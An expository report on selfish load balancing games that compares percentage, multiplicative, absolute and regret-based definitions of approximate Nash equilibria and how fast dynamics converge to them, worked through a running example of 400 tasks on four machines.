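# Approximate Nash Equilibria in Selfish Load Balancing: Definitions and Speed of Convergence

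## The load balancing game: tasks, machines and selfish moves

Selfish load balancing is a model in computer science and game theory of how tasks spread over a set of machines when each task has an agent who chooses its machine. In ordinary load balancing, a scheduler places the tasks, typically to minimize the load on the busiest machine. *Selfish Load Balancing* (Vöcking, 2007) describes a version without a scheduler, in which each agent wants their task on the machine with the smallest load. Examples include internet users choosing among mirror servers, companies choosing which of several providers will carry their traffic, and households choosing among electricity suppliers whose prices rise with demand.

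*Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 2009; conference version 1999) uses the model to study how much worse the result of selfish choice can be than the best possible assignment. *Convergence Time to Nash Equilibrium in Load Balancing* (Even-Dar, Kesselman and Mansour) studies how long the tasks keep moving before they settle. Approximate equilibria, in which some tasks could still gain by moving but none could gain much, belong mostly to this second line of work.

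### The model

There are m tasks and n machines, and each task is assigned to exactly one machine. In the basic game, all tasks have the same size, all machines are equally fast, and any task may use any machine. The load xᵢ of machine i is the number of tasks on it, so x₁ + … + xₙ = m. The cost of a task is the load of its machine.

A task's delay is the whole load on its machine, not just its own share of the work, because Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou had network links in mind. If a link splits all traffic into packets and sends a few for each user in turn, every user's transfer finishes only when nearly all the traffic is through.

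Two extensions will matter later. If machines have different speeds, a machine's load is its number of tasks divided by its speed. If tasks have different weights, the total weight of the tasks on the machine replaces the number of tasks.

Even-Dar and colleagues write n for the number of jobs and m for the number of machines, and Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou do the same for agents and links, but other papers reverse the letters. This report always uses m for the number of tasks and n for the number of machines.

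One state will serve as the example throughout. It has 400 tasks on four machines, with loads 110, 100, 100 and 90.

### Nash equilibrium

Suppose a task moves from machine i to machine j while all other tasks stay where they are. The load on machine j becomes xⱼ + 1. The move is an improving move if the task's new machine has a lower load than its old machine had before the move, that is, if xⱼ + 1 < xᵢ. A Nash equilibrium is a state without improving moves.

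Game theorists often allow players to randomize, as Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou do. Under their definition, the tasks are in equilibrium if each picks a machine uniformly at random, even though a particular draw may leave one machine crowded and another idle. Research on convergence studies how actual assignments change over time, so equilibrium here always means a definite assignment.

For equal tasks on identical machines, a state is a Nash equilibrium exactly when no two loads differ by more than 1. If xᵢ is at least xⱼ + 2, a task on machine i can move to machine j and have load xⱼ + 1, which is less than xᵢ, so the state is not an equilibrium. If all loads are within 1 of each other, xⱼ + 1 is never below xᵢ, so no task benefits from moving. A task that moves from a machine with load 101 to one with load 100 has load 101 before and after. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing* (Berenbrink,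 Friedetzky and colleagues) calls this a neutral move, and it does not count as an improvement.

The test determines the loads, except for which machines carry the larger ones. If m divided by n has quotient q and remainder r, then r machines carry q + 1 tasks and the rest carry q. With four machines, 400 tasks give every machine a load of 100, while 402 tasks give two machines a load of 101 and the other two a load of 100.

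The example state is not a Nash equilibrium. Each task on the first machine experiences a load of 110, which it could reduce to 101 by moving to either middle machine or to 91 by moving to the last one. Each task on the middle machines experiences a load of 100 and could also reduce it to 91 by moving to the last machine. Only the 90 tasks on the last machine cannot improve by moving, so 310 of the 400 tasks have an improving move.

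### Congestion games and Rosenthal's potential

The basic load balancing game is a special case of a congestion game. In a congestion game, each player chooses one of the sets of resources available to them. The cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it, and a player's cost is the sum of the costs of the resources they choose. For example, drivers choosing routes through a road network play a congestion game in which the resources are road segments. Bilò, Fanelli and colleagues (2024), in *Minimizing Rosenthal's Potential in Monotone Congestion Games*, call a congestion game singleton if every choice consists of one resource and symmetric if all players have the same choices. The basic load balancing game is both, and the cost of each resource is the number of its users.

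The economist Robert Rosenthal proved in 1973 that every congestion game has a Nash equilibrium of the definite kind. His proof uses a potential function, a single number for the whole state that falls whenever one player makes an improving move. For load balancing it is

R(x) = Σᵢ (1 + 2 + … + xᵢ) = Σᵢ xᵢ(xᵢ + 1)/2.

One way to read the formula is to imagine the tasks on a machine arriving one after another, each with a cost equal to the load when it arrives. R is the sum of these costs over all machines. It leaves out the load that later arrivals add to the cost of earlier ones, so in the example R is 20,300 while the total cost of the state is 40,200.

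When one task moves from machine i to machine j, the sum for machine i loses its last term, xᵢ, and the sum for machine j gains the term xⱼ + 1. R therefore changes by (xⱼ + 1) − xᵢ, which is the mover's new cost minus its old cost. In the example, a task that moves from the first machine to the last cuts its cost from 110 to 91, and R also drops by 19, from 20,300 to 20,281. The cost of each of the 109 tasks left behind falls by 1, and the cost of each of the 90 tasks already on the last machine rises by 1. These changes don't enter into R, so the change in R matches the mover's change in cost whichever of the 400 tasks moves.

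Every improving move lowers R, so a sequence of improving moves never revisits a state. Since there are finitely many states, the sequence must end, and it can end only in a state with no improving moves, which is a Nash equilibrium. This holds whatever order the tasks move in, and whether they choose the best machine available or just a better one.

The argument also holds when machines have different speeds or tasks have different weights. For equal tasks on machines with speeds, Even-Dar and colleagues give a potential whose change again equals the mover's change in cost. With weighted tasks, the two changes are proportional instead of equal, by a factor that depends only on the weight of the task that moves. They always have the same sign, so improving moves must still end.

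### The quadratic potential

Most papers on convergence work with a different-looking function, the sum of squared deviations from the average load:

Φ(x) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − m/n)².

Expanding the square gives Φ = 2R − m − m²/n. The last two terms do not depend on the state, so the quadratic potential Φ is twice Rosenthal's potential R plus a constant. Each move therefore changes Φ by twice the mover's change in cost.

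| State | Loads | Rosenthal's potential R | Quadratic potential Φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example state | 110, 100, 100, 90 | 20,300 | 200 |
| After one task moves from the first machine to the last | 109, 100, 100, 91 | 20,281 | 162 |
| Equilibrium | 100, 100, 100, 100 | 20,200 | 0 |

Φ is useful because it measures imbalance directly. It is 0 when all loads are equal. When n does not divide m, the loads cannot all be equal, and Berenbrink and colleagues show that the smallest possible value of Φ is r(1 − r/n), where r is the remainder when m is divided by n, and that only the Nash equilibria attain it. Φ is largest when all tasks are on one machine. For 400 tasks on four machines, this maximum is 120,000.

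### From "the moves end" to "the moves end soon"

Improving moves must end because no state recurs and the number of states is finite. This argument gives only the number of states, nᵐ, as a bound on the number of moves. For 400 tasks on four machines, that number has 241 digits. Even-Dar and colleagues state this bound for the most general version of their model before looking for better ones.

A useful bound on the number of improving moves also depends on how high the potential Φ can be at the start and how much each move must lower it. In the basic game, an improving move saves the mover at least 1 and so lowers Φ by at least 2. There can therefore be at most 60,000 improving moves from the worst possible start and at most 100 from the example state. Bilò and colleagues note that in singleton games generally, the length of any improving sequence has a polynomial bound.

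In other games, a potential does not guarantee that players reach an equilibrium quickly. *The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (2025) describes a class of games in which all players receive the same payoff, which is therefore a potential, but players who always make their best move can still need exponentially many steps from some starting points. Fabrikant, Papadimitriou and Talwar proved in *The Complexity of Pure Nash Equilibria* that finding an exact equilibrium is PLS-complete for general congestion games, a standard sign of intractability for local search. In *The Fixed-Server Locality Gap of Count–Load Assignment Games*, Li and Ma (2026) study a game close to load balancing, in which a server's cost is the number of clients times their total workload. The game has an exact potential, but they guarantee only that clients who keep making best moves eventually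 stop, not that they stop quickly.

In the potential argument, a move that saves a task almost nothing also lowers the potential by almost nothing, so a sequence may contain a great many such moves. If tasks ignore small gains, every move lowers the potential by a substantial amount, which limits the number of moves. The process then stops at an ε-Nash equilibrium, a state in which no task can, by moving alone, bring its cost below (1 − ε) times its present cost. Ignoring small gains is also plausible behaviour. Berenbrink and colleagues point out that a customer has little reason to change electricity supplier for a slight saving, since the arrival of other new customers may push the price up again.

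In the basic game, even an exact equilibrium can be reached in a polynomial number of moves, so the case for approximation has to rest on comparing the actual times needed to reach approximate and exact equilibria, not on intractability. That comparison requires defining how time is counted.

### Moves, rounds and hitting times

In sequential dynamics, one task moves at a time, and time is the number of moves. Even-Dar and colleagues describe a controller who, at each step, lets one dissatisfied task move but does not choose its destination. The potential argument applies directly here because it compares two states that differ in the position of a single task.

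In a concurrent protocol, all tasks may move in the same round, and time is the number of rounds. The potential argument now fails, because several tasks may move to the same machine at once. A task that moves to a machine with load 90 expects a load of 91, which is correct if it moves there alone. But if every dissatisfied task in the example state moves to the machine that looks best, all 310 of them arrive at the last machine together. Its load rises to 400, and in the next round they all leave again.

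Less extreme rules can fail too. Berenbrink and colleagues consider two machines where each task looks at a randomly drawn machine and moves there whenever its load is lower. If one machine has 200 tasks and the other 100, about half of the 200 draw the other machine and move, so the loads swap every round. Ashkenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and Plumb (2025), in *Simultaneous Best-Response Dynamics in Random Potential Games*, found the same pattern in a much wider setting. When two players with many options each best-respond at the same time, play quickly enters a cycle of length two. In their simulations with three or more players, it usually reached an equilibrium instead. Concurrent protocols for load balancing avoid the cycle by having a task that finds a better machine move there only with some probability, which is small when the gap between the loads is small.

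When moves are random, the time to reach an equilibrium is also random, and most results concern its average. The hitting time is the first step or round at which the process is in a state of the required kind. For example, *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* (2011) studies tasks that can see only neighbouring machines in a network, and defines T as the first time step in which the system is in a Nash equilibrium.

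A hitting time is the time at which a process first reaches a target set of states, and the process may leave that set afterwards. If the target is an exact equilibrium and tasks make only improving moves, the process stays there, because no improving move is left. For approximate equilibria, whether it stays depends on the dynamics. When equal tasks move one at a time between identical machines, the highest load never rises and the lowest never falls, so a nearly balanced state stays nearly balanced. In a concurrent protocol, such a state can become less balanced. For example, if the loads are 101, 100, 100 and 99, five tasks on the first machine may all move to the last one in the same round. The loads then become 96, 100, 100 and 104, and the quadratic potential rises from 2 to 32.

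## The percentage definition: no task can cut its cost by more than a factor

The example state, with loads 110, 100, 100 and 90, is not a Nash equilibrium. Whether it is an approximate one depends on how much a task may still gain by moving. *Convergence to Approximate Nash Equilibria in Congestion Games* (Chien and Sinclair, 2007) limits this gain to a percentage of the task's current cost, and Berenbrink and colleagues adopt that rule for load balancing.

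### The definition

Let c be a player's present cost, and let c′ be the player's cost after switching to some other choice while all other players keep theirs. For a number ε that is at least 0 and less than 1, a state is an ε-Nash equilibrium if

c′ ≥ (1 − ε)·c

for every player and every choice available to that player. Chien and Sinclair call a move an ε-move if it breaks this condition, that is, if it lowers the mover's cost by more than the fraction ε. An ε-Nash equilibrium is therefore a state without ε-moves. With ε = 0, every improving move is an ε-move and the definition is that of an exact equilibrium. With ε = 0.1, players may still be able to save up to 10% of their cost.

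Berenbrink, Hoefer and Sauerwald, in *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing on Networks*, write the condition for machines with different speeds. If Wᵢ is the total weight of the tasks on machine i and sᵢ is the machine's speed, the condition is

(1 − ε)·Wᵢ/sᵢ ≤ (Wⱼ + 1)/sⱼ

for every machine i and every machine j to which its tasks can move. In their model, tasks can move only between neighbouring machines in a network. In the basic game, j can be any other machine.

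The left side is the load a task on machine i has now, reduced by the fraction ε. The right side is the load the task would have on machine j. The "+1" is the task itself, which adds to the load of any machine it joins. Christodoulou, Koutsoupias and Spirakis, in *On the performance of approximate equilibria in congestion games*, point out that this added load is a main difference between games with individual players and models of traffic as a continuous flow. In a flow, each driver is negligibly small, so a route is as fast after the driver joins it as before.

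Without the "+1", a single task with two machines would never settle, because its own machine always has a load of 1 and the other a load of 0. The term matters less when each machine has many tasks. In the example state, the best move, from the first machine to the last, cuts a task's load from 110 to 91, a saving of 17.3%. Leaving out the "+1" would raise the saving to 18.2%. With a tenth as many tasks and loads of 11, 10, 10 and 9, leaving it out would double the saving, from 9.1% to 18.2%.

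The arriving task adds less than 1 to the load of a faster machine. Suppose one machine has speed 1 and 100 tasks, and another has speed 2 and 180 tasks. A task that moves from the slow machine to the fast one reduces its load from 100 to 181/2 = 90.5, or by 9.5%.

If tasks have different weights, the mover adds its own weight w, so Wⱼ + w should replace Wⱼ + 1, as in Berenbrink, Hoefer and Sauerwald's definition of exact equilibria for weighted tasks. *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* keeps the 1 and scales the weights so that no task weighs more than 1. The 1 is then the largest possible weight, and lighter tasks may be able to gain more than the condition suggests. For example, suppose two machines of speed 1 have 30 and 21 tasks, each of weight 0.1. Their loads, 3 and 2.1, differ by less than 1, so the condition holds even with ε = 0. Yet a task that moves from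 the first machine to the second cuts its load from 3 to 2.2, or by 27%. The discrepancy shrinks as the loads grow, and the paper proves its guarantee only for a large total weight.

For equal tasks on identical machines, comparing the highest and lowest loads gives the smallest ε that a state satisfies. A task that moves from machine i to machine j saves a fraction 1 − (xⱼ + 1)/xᵢ of its cost, which is largest when i has the highest load and j the lowest. The example state is therefore an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.173 but not for ε = 0.172.

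### Why a percentage

Percentages do not depend on the unit of cost. If the loads in the example state are delays in milliseconds, the best move saves 17.3%, and it still saves 17.3% if someone converts the delays to seconds. An absolute tolerance of 5 would change from 5 milliseconds to 5 seconds. Christodoulou and colleagues choose a percentage definition because they study the price of anarchy, the ratio of the total cost at the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total cost, and they argue that a ratio calls for a definition that is insensitive to scaling. *Multi-Leader Congestion Games with an Adversary* (2021) proves that if a game of the kind studied there has no exact equilibrium, multiplying all its costs by a large enough number gives a game that has no equilibrium within a fixed absolute tolerance either.

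Chien and Sinclair interpret ε as a fee for moving, charged as a fraction of the player's current cost. Moving from cost c to cost c′ is then worthwhile if c′ + ε·c < c, or equivalently c′ < (1 − ε)·c, so the ε-moves are the moves for which a player would pay the fee. With a 10% fee, each task on the first machine of the example state would pay 11 to save 19 by moving to the last machine. Tasks on the middle machines would have to pay 10 to save 9, so they would stay. The fee reduces the number of tasks that would gain by moving from 310 to 110.

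The effort of moving doesn't always grow with a task's current cost. Changing electricity supplier, for example, takes about the same effort whatever the size of the bill, so an absolute threshold would describe it better.

Chien and Sinclair also compare their definition with approximation in computer science, where one usually guarantees that a result is within some factor of the best possible one. They claim only that a relative tolerance is as natural as an absolute one and closer to this convention.

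The definition fits people who ignore small differences. Cheng and Jiang (2026), in *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?*, suggest that drivers might do so because they lack accurate travel times, see two similar routes as equally good, prefer a familiar route, or follow a navigation app as long as its route is close to the fastest. Scheder and Tantow (2025), in *Lexicographic PLS-complete problems*, call such players lazy.

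The definition depends on where zero lies on the cost scale. Suppose every task in the example state also has a fixed delay of 900, such as the time to reach any machine. This changes neither the improving moves nor the exact equilibria. But the best move now cuts a cost of 1,010 to 991, a saving of 1.9%, so the state is an ε-Nash equilibrium for ε = 0.02 even though no task has moved.

This problem arises in one of Chien and Sinclair's own proofs, which shows that exact equilibria can be hard to find even if an additional player never more than doubles the cost of a resource. They take a game in which finding an exact equilibrium is known to be hard and add a constant to the cost of each resource. This does not change the exact equilibria, but they warn that the approximate equilibria of the two games may be largely unrelated. A tolerance of 10% therefore means little unless the costs include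 all their fixed parts.

### The (1 + η) form

Other papers compare the present cost with a multiple of the new one. Christodoulou and colleagues and Cheng and Jiang require

c ≤ (1 + η)·c′

for every player and every alternative. Both papers call the number ε, but the letter η keeps it apart from Chien and Sinclair's ε. Scheder and Tantow write α for the whole factor 1 + η and speak of an α-equilibrium.

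Dividing both sides by 1 + η gives c′ ≥ c/(1 + η). This is Chien and Sinclair's condition if 1/(1 + η) equals 1 − ε, so the conversion is

η = ε/(1 − ε) and ε = η/(1 + η).

The two forms describe the same states, but ε gives the saving as a fraction of the present cost and η gives it as a fraction of the new cost. In the example state, the best move saves 19, which is 17.3% of the present cost of 110 and 20.9% of the new cost of 91, so the smallest ε is 0.173 and the smallest η is 0.209. The (1 + η) form suits the driver with the navigation app, who thinks of a route as 20.9% slower than the best alternative.

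When the tolerance is small, ε and η are nearly equal. For example, ε = 0.01 corresponds to η = 0.0101, and ε = 0.1 to η = 0.111. The gap widens as the tolerance grows, so ε = 0.5 corresponds to η = 1, and ε = 0.9 to η = 9. *Efficient computation of approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2011) gives an algorithm that guarantees a factor slightly above 2 in games with linear costs. In Chien and Sinclair's form, ε is then slightly above 0.5, so a player in such an equilibrium may still be able to halve their cost.

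The verbal definitions are confusing because they use "factor" for different numbers. If no player can save more than 10%, Chien and Sinclair would say that no one can improve by more than a factor of 0.1. Berenbrink and colleagues would say that no one can reduce their cost by a factor of less than 0.9. In the terms of the 2011 paper, no one can reduce it by a factor larger than 1.11.

The definitions also differ on ties. In the 2011 paper, as in Chien and Sinclair's, a player whose saving equals the tolerance is satisfied. *Improving approximate pure Nash equilibria in congestion games* (2020) requires that no one can improve by a factor of at least α, so a player who can improve by exactly α is dissatisfied. Ties are common in load balancing because loads are whole numbers. For example, a task that moves from a machine with load 100 to one with load 89 raises the second load to 90 and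 saves exactly 10%.

The two readings differ most at α = 1. Chien and Sinclair's condition then gives the exact Nash equilibria, while the "at least" wording, taken literally, would also rule out neutral moves, which leave the mover's cost unchanged. With 402 tasks on four machines, no state would qualify, because even the most balanced state has loads of 101, 101, 100 and 100, and a task on a fuller machine has a neutral move.

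### Load ratios and load gaps

Berenbrink and colleagues define ε-Nash equilibria in words that match Chien and Sinclair's condition, but they also use two other descriptions. In the overview of their results, they describe an ε-Nash equilibrium as a state in which all load ratios lie between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. In the proof, they check whether two loads differ by more than ε·m/n, where m/n is the average load.

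The overview does not define "load ratio". If it means a machine's load divided by the average load, the example state has ratios from 0.9 to 1.1 and satisfies the description with ε = 0.10. If it means one machine's load divided by another's, the largest ratio is 110/90 and the smallest possible ε is 0.222. The gap test gives 0.20, because the highest and lowest loads differ by 20 and the average is 100.

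| Condition | Smallest value for loads 110, 100, 100, 90 | Smallest value for loads 101, 101, 100, 100 |
|---|---|---|
| New cost at least (1 − ε) times old cost | 0.173 | 0 |
| Old cost at most (1 + η) times new cost | 0.209 | 0 |
| Each load within the fraction ε of the average | 0.10 | 0.005 |
| Ratio of any two loads between 1 − ε and 1 + ε | 0.222 | 0.01 |
| No two loads more than ε·m/n apart | 0.20 | 0.01 |

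The last column is an exact equilibrium, but the load-ratio and gap conditions do not give 0 for it because they leave out the "+1" and so count a one-task difference as an imbalance.

The condition that all loads are within 10% of the average is weaker than the definition it is supposed to explain, by about a factor of two. One machine may be 10% above the average and another 10% below, and a task that moves from the first to the second then cuts its cost by nearly 18% when the loads are large.

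The result still holds, because the gap test is stricter than the definition. The highest load is at least m/n, so if the lowest load is within ε·m/n of the highest, it is also within the fraction ε of the highest, and no task can cut its cost by more than that fraction. All loads are then also within the fraction ε of the average, which satisfies that reading of the overview too.

The gap test is convenient because it connects to the quadratic potential Φ. Berenbrink and colleagues show that if two loads differ by more than g, then Φ is at least g²/4. When Φ is small enough, there are no large gaps, so the state must be an ε-Nash equilibrium.

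The gap test can reject exact equilibria if ε·m/n is less than 1. The proof avoids this by assuming that m is more than (60/ε)² and n is less than the cube root of m. With ε = 0.1, this means more than 360,000 tasks. Just above that number, there are at most 71 machines, so the average load is over 5,000 and the test accepts differences of more than 500 tasks, which makes a difference of one task negligible.

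### When a tolerance changes anything

In the basic game, if all loads in a state are below 1/ε, the state is an ε-Nash equilibrium only if it is an exact one. An improving move from machine i lowers the task's cost by at least 1, which is at least a fraction 1/xᵢ of its current cost. If xᵢ is less than 1/ε, that fraction is more than ε, so the move is an ε-move.

The argument also gives a condition on the average load m/n, which, unlike the individual loads, stays fixed as tasks move. Suppose a state is an ε-Nash equilibrium but not an exact one. Then some machine has a load of at least 1/ε. No task on that machine can cut its cost by more than the fraction ε, so every other machine has a load of at least (1 − ε)/ε − 1 = 1/ε − 2. The average load is therefore more than 1/ε − 2. So if m/n is at most 1/ε − 2, every ε-Nash equilibrium is exact.

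With 400 tasks on four machines, a tolerance of 0.5% changes nothing, because the average load of 100 is below 1/0.005 − 2 = 198. A tolerance of 1% has a slight effect. It allows the state with loads 101, 100, 100 and 99, in which a task on the first machine can reduce its load by 1, or 0.99%.

As the loads grow, the same percentage allows larger imbalances. With ε = 0.1, loads of 105, 100, 100 and 95 form an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which the best move reduces a task's load by 9. With a hundred times as many tasks, loads of 10,500, 10,000, 10,000 and 9,500 also form one, although the best move reduces a task's load by 999, which is still less than 10% of 10,500.

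Differences in speed make smaller gains possible, so approximate equilibria can differ from exact ones at smaller values of ε. For whole-number speeds, Berenbrink, Hoefer and Sauerwald show that in any state that is not an exact equilibrium, some task can reduce its load by at least 1/(sᵢsⱼ) by moving from a machine of speed sᵢ to one of speed sⱼ. Its load before the move is Wᵢ/sᵢ, so the move reduces its load by at least the fraction 1/(sⱼWᵢ). The approximate and exact equilibria are therefore the same among states where the number of tasks on each machine, multiplied by the highest speed, is below 1/ε.

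Suppose a machine with speed 2 has 101 tasks and one with speed 3 has 150, so their loads are 50.5 and 50. A task that moves to the faster machine reduces its load from 50.5 to 151/3, or about 50.33, which is a reduction of 0.33%. With identical machines and loads of about 50, the smallest possible reduction outside an exact equilibrium is about 2%. A tolerance of 0.5% would keep the tasks in the first case from moving but would have no effect in the second.

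If the speeds are not whole numbers, *Distributed Selfish Load Balancing with Weights and Speeds* assumes that they are all multiples of a common factor g, with the lowest speed scaled to 1. The smallest gain is then g/(sᵢsⱼ). For speeds of 1 and 1.01, g is 0.01, and a lone task on the slower machine can reduce its load only from 1 to about 0.99 by moving to the faster one. Closer speeds allow even smaller gains, so no threshold for ε holds for all speeds.

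### Tolerances for individual tasks

Chien and Sinclair also let each player have a tolerance of their own. If player i has tolerance εᵢ, a state is an equilibrium for these tolerances if

c′ ≥ (1 − εᵢ)·c

for every player i and every alternative. They give the example of a relaxed player with a tolerance of 0.1 and a more particular one with a tolerance of 0.001. Their purpose is to find out whether particular players can force relaxed ones to keep moving.

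With a common tolerance, the loads alone determine whether a state is an equilibrium, but with individual tolerances it also matters which tasks are on which machine. Suppose four machines have loads of 105, 100, 100 and 95, and that 95 tasks have a tolerance of 0.001 while the other 305 have a tolerance of 0.1. If the 95 low-tolerance tasks are all on the last machine, the state is an equilibrium, because they already have the lowest load and no other task can cut its cost by more than 8.6%. If one of them swaps places with a high-tolerance task on the first machine, the loads stay the same, but the low-tolerance task can now cut its cost by 8.6% by moving back, far more than its tolerance of 0.1%.

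The threshold from the previous argument applies to each task separately. On identical machines, a task with tolerance εᵢ accepts every improving move while its load is below 1/εᵢ, because each such move lowers its load by at least 1. A task with a tolerance of 0.1 starts to ignore some improvements once its load reaches 10, while one with a tolerance of 0.001 does so only from a load of 1,000. With 400 tasks in total, no load can get that high, so the second task behaves as if it had no tolerance.

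## Gains measured in absolute terms or averaged over time

When moving takes the same effort whatever the load, as with a change of electricity supplier, it makes more sense to count the gain in units of cost. A state is then an approximate equilibrium with tolerance δ if

c ≤ c′ + δ

for every player and every alternative, so no player can save more than δ by moving alone. Most papers call this an additive ε-equilibrium, but the letter δ keeps it apart from the percentage ε.

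In the example state, with loads 110, 100, 100 and 90, the best move cuts a task's load from 110 to 91, so the smallest δ is 19. The fixed delay of 900 reduced the percentage saving from 17.3% to 1.9%, but it does not change δ.

Even-Dar and colleagues use the additive definition for load balancing. On identical machines with whole-number weights, every improving move saves at least 1, so for any δ below 1 the approximate equilibria are exactly the Nash equilibria. This holds at every load, whereas under a percentage ε the two can differ only once loads reach about 1/ε.

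### When the two tests disagree

Suppose the absolute tolerance is 5 and the percentage tolerance is 10%. The two tests then give opposite verdicts on the following states.

| Loads | Best move | Saving | Within 5 units? | Within 10%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, 10, 10, 8 | from 12 to 9 | 3, or 25% | yes | no |
| 10,030, 10,000, 10,000, 9,970 | from 10,030 to 9,971 | 59, or 0.59% | no | yes |

The two tolerances are equal for a task with a load of 50, because 10% of 50 is 5. The percentage test is stricter than the absolute test for tasks with lower loads and looser for tasks with higher loads.

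### Payoffs between 0 and 1

General game theory usually uses the additive version, partly to handle equilibria that a computer cannot write down exactly. Players may have to randomize, and in some three-player games every equilibrium involves irrational probabilities. Allowing a small additive error solves this problem. Load balancing does not have it because its equilibria are assignments of whole tasks.

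An additive tolerance depends on the unit of cost. Researchers who use one therefore first scale all payoffs to a fixed range, usually from 0 to 1, so that a tolerance of 0.01 means the same in every game. Chen, Deng and Teng (2007) do this in *Settling the Complexity of Computing Two-Player Nash Equilibria*.

After scaling, the additive condition is weaker than the relative one. Chen and colleagues note that every relative ε-equilibrium of a scaled game is also an additive ε-equilibrium, because a fraction ε of a number no larger than 1 is at most ε.

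In load balancing, the highest possible load is m, so dividing all loads by m gives values between 0 and 1. The saving of 19 in the example state becomes 19/400, or 0.0475, so the state passes with a tolerance of 0.05. This tolerance allows a saving of 20 tasks when the average load is 100. With more machines, it allows more imbalance relative to the average. If 400 tasks share 20 machines, one machine can have 39 tasks while the other 19 machines have 19 each. A task on the crowded machine could cut its load from 39 to 20, almost by half, and the state still passes. This happens because the loads are divided by m, the load when all tasks are on one machine, while the average load is only m/n.

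Scaling can also treat players unequally. In a polymatrix game, each player plays two-player games against several neighbours at once, so players with many neighbours can earn more. *Computing Approximate Nash Equilibria in Polymatrix Games* (2014) therefore divides each player's payoffs by their number of neighbours, but this works well only if every two-player game uses the full range from 0 to 1.

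### Regret

Both tests judge a single state. A driver who chooses a route every morning can instead judge a whole period. The driver's regret over T days is

(average cost over the T days) − (average cost of the best fixed route over the same days).

In the example from the discussion of concurrent protocols, two machines with loads of 200 and 100 swap loads every round. A task that always stayed on the same machine would have an average load of 150. But two thirds of the tasks are on the crowded machine in every round, so the average load over all tasks is about 167, and the average regret is about 17.

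A no-regret algorithm is a rule for choosing options that brings a player's regret to 0 as T grows, whatever the other players do. One example is exponential weights, in which a player keeps a weight for each option, lowers it after every bad experience, and chooses options with probability proportional to their weights. With n parallel links and costs between 0 and 1, the regret falls below δ after on the order of (log n)/δ² rounds.

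Players can all have no regret without being at a Nash equilibrium. Blum, Even-Dar and Ligett (2010) note in *Routing Without Regret* that even in small two-player games, no-regret algorithms can cycle and leave both players worse off than at any Nash equilibrium. Panageas, Skoulakis and colleagues (2023) stress in *Semi Bandit Dynamics in Congestion Games* that no-regret play can also fail to reach a Nash equilibrium in congestion games with finitely many players. In these games it leads only to a coarse correlated equilibrium, a pattern of joint play in which no player would gain by committing in advance to one fixed choice. Such a pattern can even include choices that are always worse than some alternative.

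### Routing with infinitesimal users

Blum and colleagues obtained a positive result for routing games with infinitely many users, each negligibly small. Total traffic is one unit, and each link's cost lies between 0 and 1 and never falls as traffic rises. They assume nothing about the users' strategies except low regret. Most earlier work on load balancing fixed a particular protocol, although Even-Dar and Mansour, in *Fast Convergence of Selfish Rerouting*, also considered rerouting rules that are themselves equilibria.

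Blum and colleagues measure how far a day's traffic is from equilibrium by the average gain, which is the average cost of all users minus what their average cost would be if each had the cheapest route at that day's congestion. If the loads of the example state were a flow, the average cost would be 100.5 and the cheapest machine would cost 90, so the average gain would be 10.5, although users on the first machine could gain 20. A few users could therefore still gain a lot when the average gain is small, but if it is at most 0.01, no more than a tenth of the traffic can gain more than 0.1.

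They first look at the time-average traffic, that is, the average amount of traffic on each link over T days. If costs are linear, the proof has three steps:

- The total cost of the average traffic is at most the average of the daily total costs, because total cost is a convex function of traffic.
- The average daily cost is within δ of the cost of the best fixed routes, because users have regret of at most δ.
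- The average cost of a route over time equals its cost at the average traffic, because costs are linear.

The average traffic therefore has an average gain of at most δ. On n parallel links, this takes on the order of (log n)/δ² days. For general cost functions, the bound on the number of days grows like 1/δ⁴ and also depends on the steepest slope of any cost function.

The same inequalities limit how much costs can change from day to day. If a link's cost is high on the days when many users choose it and low on the days when few do, users incur a higher average cost than if they spread themselves in the same proportions every day. This excess is regret, so when regret is low, the cost of each link is close to its cost at the average traffic on most days. Blum and colleagues conclude that the average gain is at most δ on all but a fraction δ of the days. The required regret shrinks like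 δ⁴, and exponential weights needs time proportional to one over the square of the regret, so the number of days grows like 1/δ⁸. Blum and colleagues suspect that this bound is not tight.

Some dependence on the slope of the latency functions is unavoidable. Suppose one link has latency 0 until it carries a third of the traffic and 1 above that, while another has latency 0 until it carries two thirds and 1 above that. Traffic can alternate between slightly overloading one link and slightly overloading the other. Each link then has latency 1 on half the days, so always using the same link gives an average latency of 1/2. The users also average 1/2, because about a third of them have latency 1 on one day and about two thirds on the next. They have almost no regret, and the average traffic is at equilibrium. Yet every day at least a third of the users have latency 1 when the other link has latency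 0.

Even if route costs rise only gently with traffic, the result cannot hold every day. Users need to try bad routes now and then, especially if they learn only the cost of the route they took, and many may do so on the same day. But no user has to fear being among the unlucky few every day. On most days, each user's average cost over the whole period is close to the cost of that day's best route.

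### The average can converge while the days do not

*The route to chaos in routing games* (Chotibut, Falniowski and colleagues, 2019) studies users who choose between two routes using exponential weights with a fixed learning rate, where each route's delay is proportional to its traffic. Traffic stops converging once total demand exceeds a threshold. Users all shift away from the crowded route at once, and if demand is large, they overshoot.

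If the equilibrium split is 50–50, the traffic ends up alternating between two states. As demand grows, almost all users take the same route on any given day, and the average cost approaches twice its equilibrium value. With any other equilibrium split, enough demand makes the traffic chaotic. In all these cases, the time-average traffic still converges exactly to the equilibrium. This does not contradict Blum and colleagues, because these users have large regret. So convergence of the average alone is weak evidence that users are ever near equilibrium.

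A guarantee can thus apply to the average over all rounds, to most rounds, or to the current round. Researchers call a guarantee for the current round last-iterate convergence, where an iterate is the set of strategies used in one round.

### How fast the gains shrink

Vu, Antonakopoulos and Mertikopoulos, in *Fast Routing under Uncertainty* (2021), consider a navigation app that recommends routes to infinitesimal users, observes travel times and updates its recommendations. When travel times are noisy, exponential weights converges at a rate of order 1/√T, but this rate is for the average of past recommendations. An accelerated method converges at a rate of order 1/T² without noise but fails to converge with noise. The paper's method achieves both rates without knowing in advance whether there is noise, and the rates hold for the routes it actually recommends.

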